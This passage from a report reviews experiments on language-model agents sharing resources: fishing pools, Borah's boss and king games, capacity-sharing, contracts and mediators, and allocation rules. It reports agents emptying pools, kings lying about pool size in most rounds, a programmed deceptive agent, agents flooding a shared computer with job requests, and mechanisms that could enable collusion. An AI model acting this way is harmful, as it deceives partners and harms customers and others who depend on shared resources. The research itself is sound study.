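The numbers work the same way in the other two scenarios, where shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models of the time, with five copies of one model in each group and five runs per scenario. GPT-4o groups did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs (8 of 15). Claude 3 Opus managed 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo 40%, Qwen-110B 20% and GPT-4 6.7%, while most of the others never lasted the year. Many of the weaker models emptied the pool at the first harvest, before any agent could speak.

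Those models are long out of date, so their scores now matter less than what the experiments suggest about causes. The experimenters removed the discussion for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Communication reduced overuse by 21% (22% elsewhere in the paper). More than half of what the agents said was negotiation, and they mostly settled on catches at or below the sustainable limit. Only about 1% was excuses or punishment. An agent that had caught too much usually avoided the subject.

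Piatti and colleagues also tried *universalization*, which means judging the morality of an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. But that amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence gave agents the result of a calculation they would otherwise have had to do themselves, as well as a reason to think about the others. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

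Some evidence suggests the calculation mattered. When the experimenters asked models to choose a harvest with no group to talk to, even the best picked a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. The models that did so more often also kept the pool from running out for longer. This is only a correlation, and the models differed in many other ways.

In a further test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch fell by almost half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer caught a lot in its first month and then cut back after the others argued with it.

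### The 2025 replication

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in every run, and so did DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not included. The smaller models collapsed within two months. Adding the sentence about everyone's catch increased GPT-4o-mini's survival time from one month to 12.

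Agents can keep the lake alive and still catch less than they safely could. The GPT-4-turbo agents caught 120 tons each over the year, which is the sustainable maximum, but the GPT-4o agents caught only 71. The added sentence raised the GPT-4o agents' catch to 116, so they seem to have been cautious because they were unsure where the limit was.

Curvo and colleagues then mixed models. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first but cut back after the discussion, and the lake lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake lasted the year in one run out of three. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month. Curvo and colleagues take this as evidence that strong models can improve the behaviour of weak ones. The weak agents did change their behaviour, but this didn't always save the lake.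 With four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, it lasted less than four months on average.

The most relevant result for separate resources comes from a variant about household rubbish. The agents have to give up some of their own time and resources to remove rubbish that piles up in a shared house before the house becomes unlivable. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the lake scenario and changed only the story. Eight of eleven models kept the house livable for 12 months in every run, whereas only three of the same eleven had sustained the fish for that long in every run. The agents also talked about taking turns, which they never did in the lake scenario.

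Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Another possible explanation is that cooperating means holding back at the lake but doing a job in the house. Huynh and colleagues found that models often contribute a fair share out of habit, whatever the incentives, and such a habit would help in the house but not at the lake. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the second is, models that fail in pool experiments could still be fairly reliable suppliers.

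### Equal and unequal power

The newest models in these pool experiments appear in Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. Each may take up to $30 a round. They can't talk, but they see a summary of earlier rounds. An agent that takes z earns

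z/3 + (what remains in the pool)/4

When agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each sustained the pool for 12 rounds in all five of its runs. The other model in the main comparison, o4-mini, did so in two of five.

GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in the first month of the replication, also got a perfect score in Borah's equal-power game, so this result isn't good evidence that newer models have solved the problem. The payoffs probably explain much of the difference. In Borah's game, taking $3 more earns an agent 1 and costs it 0.75 through its share of what remains, so the immediate gain is only 0.25. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of whatever it takes, and what it leaves brings it nothing until later. Agents therefore have much less incentive to overuse the pool in Borah's game.

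Borah was mainly interested in what happens when one agent has more power than the others. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three took, but still can't take more than $30. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In a final version, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round and may lie about it. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

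| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only five runs in each cell, small differences mean little, but the drop for GPT-5 between boss and king is too large to be chance. Across the eleven models Borah ran, survival fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. For two of the models, replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels barely changed the results, so the agents weren't simply acting out a story about tyrants.

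The kings' seemingly greedy behaviour was also bad for the kings. Suppose each of the other three takes $15, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 20 and the pool grows back to $120, so it would earn 240 over 12 rounds if everyone kept taking $15. Taking all $75 earns the king 25 but leaves it with no pool from then on. Yet GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left, and their pools collapsed in the first round.

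When Borah tested the same model with written questions, it chose a sustainable amount every time. Borah therefore concludes that the collapses come from how the leader behaves and not from poor reasoning. That is right in that the models could do the sums, but a king that gives up 240 to get 25 hasn't applied them to its own decision. In GovSim, the models that did better on such questions kept their pools alive longer. Given Borah's result, being able to work out the limit may be necessary for sustaining a pool but not enough.

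GPT-4o was the most restrained model in the main comparison. Its kings took about $15 a round until round 11 and about $75 in round 12. One of them wrote that sustainability no longer mattered because this was the final month, which was sensible reasoning given the payoffs.

When kings could lie about the pool, they lied in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by announcing less than was there. Lying made the final shares less equal but had no clear effect on how long the pool lasted. The $30 limit had a much larger effect. Pools lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

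Borah borrowed the roles from an earlier experiment with people, in which each group played a single round. The human kings took about $18 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took about the same and GPT-4o-mini's took $73, even though the models, unlike the people, had eleven more rounds to play.

A king's power over the pool is the closest these experiments come to a holder's power over its resource, because one agent's choice can ruin everyone. But a king does the damage by taking, and gains from it, at least for one round. In the original food, water and power game, a holder that supplies nothing when the others supply 10 gets nothing.

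### Fixed capacity and no communication

Fish that nobody catches this month are still there next month, but an unused hour of computing time is lost. When a resource has a fixed capacity in each period, restraint doesn't save anything for later, and the agents' problem is to avoid all requesting it at once.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tests this game with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two units. The game lasts 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, every agent either requests a unit or stays away, without communicating. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and there is room, or if it stays away and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents know the capacity and see the total number of requests in recent rounds.

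If four agents share two units and each flips a coin to decide whether to ask for one, they overload the system 31.25% of the time, because three or more ask at once. Groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it 53.8% of the time, and groups of larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so 72.5% of the time.

Mori and Johnson argue that cleverer agents do worse because they all see the same short history, find the same pattern in it and act on it together. In their model, if the choices of every pair of N agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if the agents chose independently. But correlation can't be the whole explanation for the larger models, because their agents also made too many requests on average. The capacity was 2 and an overload needs at least three requests,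 so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average of at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, requests per round.

The comparison by size is also shaky. The 43 runs differed in several ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that this may account for some of the gap. In groups of three large models sharing one unit, the overload rate varied with personality, from 25% for cautious agents to 81% for agents told to expect past patterns to continue and 89% for optimists. The study is good evidence that language models don't spread out their requests by themselves, but it only weakly supports the claim that more capable models are worse at it.

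In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list "competitive resource overreach" as a multi-agent risk in which agents' separate decisions add up to congestion. The Claude agents that sent 2.4 million job requests to a shared computer are an extreme example. Huang and colleagues also studied queues for cheap computing time, where an agent could pay a fee to secure its place. Pairs of agents sometimes moved each other forward and left the rest waiting. Huang and colleagues also report that warnings and instructions to be fair often failed to stop exploitative behaviour when it still benefited the agents.

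In a queue, a pair can gain from this kind of alliance because they can take whatever the others don't get. The food and power holders, however, gain nothing by shutting out the water holder, since they can't make a bundle without water.

### How pools differ from separate holders

None of these pool experiments gives an agent sole control of a resource the others lack. The resulting differences are easiest to see by comparison with the original food, water and power game.

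| | One shared pool | Food, water and power |
|---|---|---|
| What cooperation requires | Taking less | Supplying more |
| Effect of one very cautious agent | More is left for the others | Everyone gets fewer bundles |
| Effect of one uncooperative agent | The others can make up for it, up to a point | Nobody gets any bundles if it supplies nothing |
| What a shortage reveals | Agents took too much in total | Which resource is missing, and so who supplies it |
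| Effect of a known last round | The reason for restraint disappears | None |

Restraint preserves a shared pool. The GPT-4o agents in the replication caught about 40% less than they could have, and they lost only the fish they didn't catch. But when each agent controls one resource, an equally cautious water holder that supplies 6 units instead of 10 causes a shortage for everyone, including itself.

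A shared pool also withstands a single bad agent better than separately controlled resources do. If one fisher takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, the lake falls to 80 by the second month. The four can then hold it there by cutting their catch to 5 tons each, even if the fifth keeps taking 20. This is unfair to the four, but it gives them time to argue, which sometimes worked in GovSim. A water holder that supplies nothing stops all production in the same round, however generous the others are.

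Finding out who is responsible for a shortage should be easier when each resource has one known supplier. A fisher who sees only the total stock can't tell which of the others took too much. GovSim avoids this problem by showing everyone's catch after every harvest, so it doesn't test how agents cope without that information. Yao and colleagues' Gemini agents did badly when they could see only a total. If the water runs out in a settlement with one water holder, everybody knows who was supposed to supply it, but they still have to find out whether the holder refused or couldn't.

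Acting alike also has opposite effects in the two settings. Four agents that share two units of capacity need to make different choices, so reasoning the same way is a problem. Holders need to choose the same level, and copies of one model are likely to do that without discussion. The similarity that Mori and Johnson regard as a hazard would then be an advantage, provided the copies choose a high level.

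The last row of the table applies only to the original game, where a holder benefits from its own supply in the same round. If holders need one another's goods to produce the next round's output, a known last round gives each a reason to stop delivering, much as it gave GPT-4o's kings a reason to empty the pool.

### Which findings should carry over

What follows is inference, because the experiments above didn't test agents that each control a different resource, and the models that Kumar and colleagues tested did far better in the weakest-link game than with a common pool.

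The difficulty with delayed effects probably carries over, at least where each holder's production depends on the others. Catching 11 tons instead of 10 looks harmless for a month or two, and so does keeping back a fifth of the water. In both cases the agent has to work out what its choice will do several rounds later and then act on the answer. Borah's kings often passed a test of the first step but failed at the second. A holder could likewise hoard even though it could explain why hoarding would leave it worse off.

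Talk should also help holders, and it may help them more than it helps fishers. A fisher who promises to catch 10 tons can catch more that month by breaking the promise, but a holder that promises to supply 10 units gains nothing by breaking its promise if the others keep theirs, unless it loses more by supplying them than it gets back. Holders would do better to talk before they supply anything. In GovSim, the agents made their first harvest without talking, and many groups never reached a second.

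Asking what would happen if everyone did the same should also encourage holders to cooperate, because if everyone withheld, nobody would have any bundles. But here it implies supplying more, whereas in a pool it implied taking less. It also gives no guidance on what to do when another holder has already stopped supplying.

Agents in shared-pool experiments learn to hold back when the resource is running low. Of the lessons from these experiments, this is the one most likely to reverse when each agent controls one resource. It is correct for fishing in a shared lake, because a smaller stock of fish supports a smaller catch. But an agent that learned it there and then took charge of the only water supply might release less water as stocks fell, even when it should release more because the shortage is temporary and it has a reserve.

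## Rules and agreements that restore supply

The groups described so far ran short for different reasons, so no single remedy suits them all. A holder that doubts the others will supply needs assurance that it won't be supplying alone. Assurance doesn't help a holder that loses on every bundle, which needs payment instead.

| Why supply fails | What can restore it | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
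| Holders doubt one another | Messages or conditional pledges | Every holder sees every promise, and most promises are true |
| A holder gains by supplying less or charging more | Binding agreements or repeated dealings | Someone can check what each holder delivers |
| A holder loses by supplying | Contracts with side payments | The others have something to pay with |
| Holders can't agree on shares | A fixed rule for dividing the resources | Holders give up control of what they supply |
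| Fear leads to hoarding | A reserve with a release rule | A surplus to fill it from |
| A single holder breaks down or refuses | A second supplier | The second source doesn't fail with the first |

### Conditional pledges

Suppose each of the three holders pledges an amount, and all then deliver only the lowest pledge. In the running example, each holder earns exactly that amount. With pledges of 10, 4 and 10, each delivers 4 and earns 4.

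| Rule | Food holder earns | Water holder earns | Power holder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies what it chose | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Each delivers the lowest pledge | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the second rule, pledging 10 can't leave a holder worse off than pledging less. If its pledge would have been the lowest, raising it produces more bundles, and otherwise raising it changes nothing. A holder in a group of three normally needs to be 71% confident in each of the others before it supplies 10, but with conditional pledges it needs no confidence in what they will pledge. The group could still produce no bundles, because one holder can't change the result if the other two pledge nothing, though none of them has a reason to pledge so little.

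The holders still have to deliver what they pledged. In the original game they want to, because a holder that breaks its pledge loses 2 for every 1 it saves. But a pump might break after everyone has pledged, and the food and power holders would then waste 10 units each. If the holders each deliver one unit at a time and stop when any unit is missing, a breakdown wastes at most one unit from each of the others.

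The same rule, under which both holders deliver the lower of their two pledges, would keep supply from falling when the resources are imperfect complements. In that example, a unit cost 1.44 and each holder gained by supplying a third less than its partner. Under the rule, each holder earns 0.56 per unit, so it does best to pledge 10 and earn 5.6. But a holder that then secretly delivers only 6.7 earns 6.4, so this agreement needs enforcement as well as an announcement.

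Pledges alone fail when a holder loses by supplying, as the water holder does when costs are 1, 1 and 3. The water holder pledges nothing unless the rule includes a side payment, such as the 1.5 per bundle worked out earlier. With that payment, all three holders do best by pledging 10.

The payment needs more care when water costs more to supply as the well gets deeper. In the earlier example, the water holder preferred 4 bundles although 8 were best for the group. A flat rate would have to be 2 per bundle to get it to supply 8, which would leave the food and power holders with nothing. They could instead offer it 5 in total on condition that it delivers all 8. The water holder would then earn 5 instead of 4, and the other two would earn 5.5 each instead of 4.

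### True and false messages

Holders who can't make binding commitments can still talk to each other. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested how much a one-word message helps. Four language-model agents played a Stag Hunt in which each earned 10 if all four hunted the stag. An agent that hunted a hare earned 3 whatever the others did, and an agent that hunted the stag earned nothing unless all the others did too. In one condition, each agent could broadcast one word to the group before choosing.

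Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them when the four agents ran on different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), and from 52.2% to 100% in groups made up of two pairs from the same model family. The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they don't name an action. A holder should therefore announce a specific amount, such as "10 units", instead of a general willingness to cooperate.

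This game is easier than the running example. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if the chance that all three others do the same is above 30%, whereas a holder in the running example needs that chance to be above 50%. Even so, honest messages worked less well in a later study of the same game with the same four models. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds, and 89% of individual choices were for the stag.

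Messages had a less certain effect in Madmoun and Lahlou's second game. Agents received 20 tokens a round and put some into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Agents could then pay to punish one another. With messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

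However, the two earnings figures may not cover the same number of rounds. In a version that multiplied the pot by 4, agents with messages contributed everything and earned 480. Under the printed rules, contributing everything earns 80 a round, so 480 corresponds to six rounds, not the stated ten. Agents without messages contributed 55% and earned 457.9, which would take at least nine rounds. If the games with messages were also shorter in the first version, agents in that version earned more per round with messages (21.3) than without (18.4).

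El Mir and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an agent lies. They programmed one of the four agents to broadcast "stag" and then hunt a hare in all five rounds. This guaranteed zero group cooperation, because a stag hunt needs all four. The other three agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Agents running on Qwen and Llama often kept hunting the stag and earned 0.45 a round, while those on Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly switched to hares and earned 2.42.

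The liar in this experiment lied only because it was programmed to, since it earned 3 a round and could have earned 10 by being honest. In the original food, water and power game, a holder also gains nothing from a false promise. The result applies better to sabotage, to faults that a holder doesn't report, and to games in which a holder can profit from a partner's full supply.

Agents also cooperated less when told that they couldn't see every message. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when El Mir and colleagues told them that each would see only its two neighbours' messages, and in 100% when the same limit applied but the prompt didn't mention it. El Mir and colleagues conclude that worrying about hidden information reduced cooperation more than the missing information itself. But the prompts that left out the limit also left out the number of players. That version of the prompt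 raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when messages weren't limited, so the wording explains part of the difference.

Hiding the limits from holders would be a poor remedy because it would fail as soon as they found out. A public list of pledges is safer because each holder can see everyone's pledges and knows that the others can too.

### Contracts

A contract can change what an agent gains by withholding. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, applied this idea to reinforcement learners. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Their contract requires a defector to pay the other agent 1.5.

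With the contract, a lone defector and its partner both lose 1.5. Each agent now does better by cooperating whatever the other does: it loses 1 instead of 1.5 if the other cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 2 if the other defects. Both want to accept the contract, because without it they would both defect and lose 2 each.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If every agent can observe everything that happens and the contract can set large enough payments, then every equilibrium that doesn't rest on an empty threat maximizes the group's total payoff.

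The total may be shared very unequally, because the proposer can keep the whole gain by offering terms that leave the others no better off than if they had refused. With costs of 1, 1 and 3, a food holder who makes the offer can have the power holder pay the water holder 1 per bundle. This leaves both of them with nothing, while the food holder earns 1 per bundle. Letting several agents make proposals is an imperfect solution, because the proof then fails and the group may get less than it could. Capping the payments can make the result fairer, but may also reduce the total.

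The experiments included a game much like the one with costly water. An ambulance approaches a merge behind a line of cars. Each time step reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. The group does best if the cars let the ambulance through, but the cars lose reward by waiting. When the ambulance could offer to pay the cars, the total reward was much higher than when the agents trained separately without contracts.

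In a harder game called Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning brings no reward. Letting agents reward each other didn't help, because an agent has no reason to give a reward once the river is clean. Contracts that rewarded agents for each piece of rubbish they removed did help, but larger groups had trouble learning to use them because agents were judging contracts before they had learned how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues first imposed contracts at random, so agents could learn what each one was worth, and only then trained them to propose and accept contracts. This worked about as well as having one program control all the agents, and often better. However, the researchers had designed the available types of contract by hand, which would be harder in a less familiar setting.

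### Four mechanisms compared

Christoffersen and colleagues studied one mechanism. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four mechanisms using six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models as players.

The four mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another.
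- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Players may let a mediator choose for them. They know its plan in advance, and the plan can depend on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

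To set up a mediator or contract, each player proposed one, the group voted, and each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal. A typical mediator cooperates for everyone if all players delegate to it, and otherwise defects for those who did. With two supply levels, such a mediator has the same effect as a conditional pledge.

The main tests used four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the first two columns of figures, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The second column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. The Stag Hunt column gives average points, and the maximum appears to be 5.

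| Mechanism | Social dilemmas, equal mix of models | Social dilemmas, after selection | Stag Hunt, equal mix of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – | 4.96 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.33 |

Contracts did best in the social dilemmas and worst of the four mechanisms in the Stag Hunt, where the players only had to trust one another. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, averaged about 3.5 points with contracts in that game, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for such models. The original food, water and power game has the same structure as a Stag Hunt, so its resource holders probably need only the simpler remedies, though contracts become worthwhile when a holder gains by withholding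 a resource.

On the same scale, repetition scored 0.77 in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma but only 0.33 in the three-player public goods game. Mediation fell from 0.83 to 0.47, while contracts scored about the same in both games (0.84 and 0.88). The third player may explain part of repetition's lower score, because a player who stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts the partner who cooperated, but the games differ in other ways too.

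Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players, though repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds. The proof assumes that every player prefers the cooperative outcome to the poor equilibrium. A water holder that loses 1 on every bundle doesn't prefer cooperation, so the others can't persuade it by threatening to stop production. Of the four mechanisms, only contracts can help in that case, because they can include payments.

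The proof also does not eliminate the old equilibrium, because players who all expect defection can still defect and reject every contract. The experiments did not test enforcement, because the software carried out each mediator's plan and made each payment automatically. Holders of real food and water would need someone to measure deliveries and collect the payments owed.

### Repetition and reputation among holders

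Holders that meet repeatedly can threaten to stop supplying anyone that cheats, and this threat is severe when the resources are complements. In the example with imperfect complements, a holder earns 5.6 a round at full supply and can earn 6.4 once by cutting back. If its partner then stops supplying for good, it earns nothing afterwards. The holder therefore gains nothing by cheating as long as there is at least a 12.5% chance of another round after each one.

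The three sellers in Cournot's example need a much higher chance of meeting again, at least 57% after each round, for the low joint price to be worth keeping. Each seller earns 0.083 a round at that price and 0.111 in a round when it alone doubles its price. If the others respond by returning to separate pricing, it still earns 0.0625 a round from then on.

Threatening severe retaliation is dangerous if a holder can mistake a broken pump for a refusal to supply, so holders need to find out why a delivery fell short before anyone retaliates.

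Reputation suits larger groups in which agents can choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents give one another a rating from −1 to 1 and a short written description. They update both after each encounter, pass on gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. In three settings, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and an investment game, cooperation lasted with RepuNet and broke down without it. Agents with good reputations formed close groups and shut out those that exploited others.

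Ren and colleagues found that removing any part of the system, including the option to cut ties, reduced cooperation. But holders can't cut ties with the only water supplier. In a fixed group of three, they also already know one another's records, so a formal rating would add little.

Even where partners change, a good record doesn't always bring better treatment. The models in CoopEval cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They also defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so a reputation system that works this way mostly spreads distrust.

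### Central allocation

When bundles are private, the holders must also divide them, and market prices may not determine each holder's share. A central allocator can apply a fixed rule instead. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a well-known rule for computing centres whose users need several resources in different proportions.

In their example, a centre has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of the second user's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. A user's *dominant resource* is the one its tasks use the largest share of. For the first user this is memory, since each task takes 22% of the total, and for the second it is processors, since each task takes 33%. The allocator repeatedly starts a task for whichever user has the smaller share of its dominant resource.

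| Task started for | First user's share of memory | Second user's share of processors | Processors left | Gigabytes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second user | 0% | 33% | 6 | 17 |
| First user | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 |
| First user | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 |
| Second user | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 |
| First user | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 |

The first user runs three tasks and the second runs two. If they had split everything in half, they would have had enough for 2.25 and 1.5 tasks.

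Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the rule has four properties when resources and tasks are divisible. Each user does at least as well as with an equal split, and no user would prefer another's allocation. No user can get more without another getting less. Finally, no user gains by misstating what its tasks need. For example, if the first user claimed to need 8 gigabytes per task, it would receive enough for only 1.8 real tasks.

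Three holders that need food, water and power in equal amounts would each get a third of the bundles. With 10 units of each resource in the pool, each holder would get 3.3 bundles, so they would have nothing to bargain about. The rule also removes the reward that market prices gave for pouring water away, since a water holder that brings 9 units instead of 10 gets only 3 bundles.

This rule works only if the holders have already handed over their resources. A water holder that secretly kept the tenth unit would get 3 bundles from the pool and could then offer to combine its unit with the leftover food and power. If the allocator let it keep that bundle, it would finish with 4. Ghodsi and colleagues' proof covers users who lie about what they need, but not owners who keep part of the supply. The rule also doesn't compensate a holder whose resource costs more to produce.

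An allocator can also find good trades without taking control, as the mediator did in Erdogan and colleagues' two-resource markets, but the holders may then reject its proposals.

### Second suppliers, reserves and priorities

Some remedies make the group less dependent on each holder. If each of three holders supplies its resource 90% of the time and they fail independently, all three resources are available 73% of the time. A second, equally reliable water supplier raises this to 80%, and backups for all three raise it to 97%. The backups help much less if one event can disable both suppliers of a resource, as the cold disabled many power stations in Texas.

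A second supplier also weakens a holder's power over prices. Suppose competition drives the price of water to zero in Cournot's example. The food and power owners then raise their prices from 0.25 to 0.33 each, so the price of the bundle falls only from 0.75 to 0.67. If competition drives the price of food to zero too, the power owner charges 0.5, which is then the price of the whole bundle. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding competition to the last few monopolies.

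However, two water suppliers can create a new coordination problem. Each would prefer that the other pump, so both may wait, or both may pump and waste half the water. Naming one the main supplier and the other the backup avoids this, provided the backup gets paid for standing ready.

A reserve needs a rule about when to fill it. In the earlier storm example, frightened holders kept back so much that production collapsed. Suppose they may store only what they produce beyond 80, the delivery each needs for full production. When the storm cuts deliveries to 75, each holder still produces 94. It stores 14 and passes on 80, so everyone returns to full production in the next round. In a deeper shortage, they would also have to release earlier savings. A shared reserve can be smaller than separate ones. If a shortage will hit either the food holder or the power holder but not both, one shared store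 of water can protect whichever is hit, so they don't each need their own.

When a resource runs short, it should go first to those who supply the other resources. Suppose a power station normally sends 4 units to homes, 3 to the pumps and 3 to the farm, and a storm takes away 3 of the 10. Cutting everyone by 30% reduces the next round's water and food, which in turn reduces the power station's output. If the homes absorb the whole cut, the pumps and the farm can keep working. Priority lists can leave out facilities that matter, as they did in Texas, but they also need checking for facilities that don't belong, because every customer has a reason to claim that others depend on it.

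### Ostrom's principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for long periods. These were shared resources, so applying the principles to cases where each agent controls a separate resource takes some judgement.

Her first principle calls for clear limits on who may use the resource. Holders need this less on the supply side, since each already knows which resource it controls, but they still have to decide who may receive the bundles. The principle that costs should match benefits suits them well, because it supports paying the water holder more when water is expensive to produce. The principle that people affected by the rules should be able to help change them also suits them, because costs and needs change.

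Monitoring, gradual penalties and cheap ways to settle disputes probably matter most. In the example with imperfect complements, a holder gains 0.8 by cutting its supply from 10 to 6.7. A fine of 1 outweighs that gain without stopping production, whereas cutting off the holder's food would hurt everyone. A quick hearing can establish whether a broken pump caused the shortfall before anyone has to pay a fine.

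Ostrom's other two principles are that outside authorities should respect the users' right to organise, and that larger systems should have several layers of rules. The second could suit a region where several settlements each have their own holders and share a backup supply.

### Who makes the rules, and who pays for them

The choice of remedy depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They argue that each organisation's control over failures decreases from the first situation to the last.

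A single owner of the food, water and power agents can order them to supply 10 units or can install an allocator. If the agents have different owners, the owners must first agree on pledges, payments and inspections. In an open environment, a holder may not know who runs the other agents or where to send a complaint. Second suppliers are especially useful there, because a holder can arrange one without the other holders' consent.

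A central allocator adds another point of failure. If three holders and an allocator each work 90% of the time, and supply stops when any of them fails, the group is supplied 66% of the time, compared with 73% without the allocator. The holders can avoid most of this loss by continuing to deliver the last agreed amounts while the allocator is down. An allocator that favours one side is harder to guard against. Borah's kings took far more than their share once they could choose last without a limit, and an allocator working for the food holder could do the same. Publishing the rule and every allocation would let the other holders check whether the allocator follows the rule.

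Agents that can coordinate well can use that ability against outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude. Conditional pledges that lower prices among owners of complements can raise them among rivals. Suppose three owners of complements each name a price, and all must charge the lowest one named. Each does best to name 1/6, so the price of a bundle falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If three rivals sell the same good and each must sell only the smallest quantity anyone names, each again does best to name 1/6, but the price rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

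The sellers earn the same in both cases, so a regulator that checked only whether the agents had cooperated couldn't tell the two agreements apart. It would have to check whether customers got more or less as a result. Even the first agreement leaves half the settlers without a bundle, although the owners have plenty to spare.
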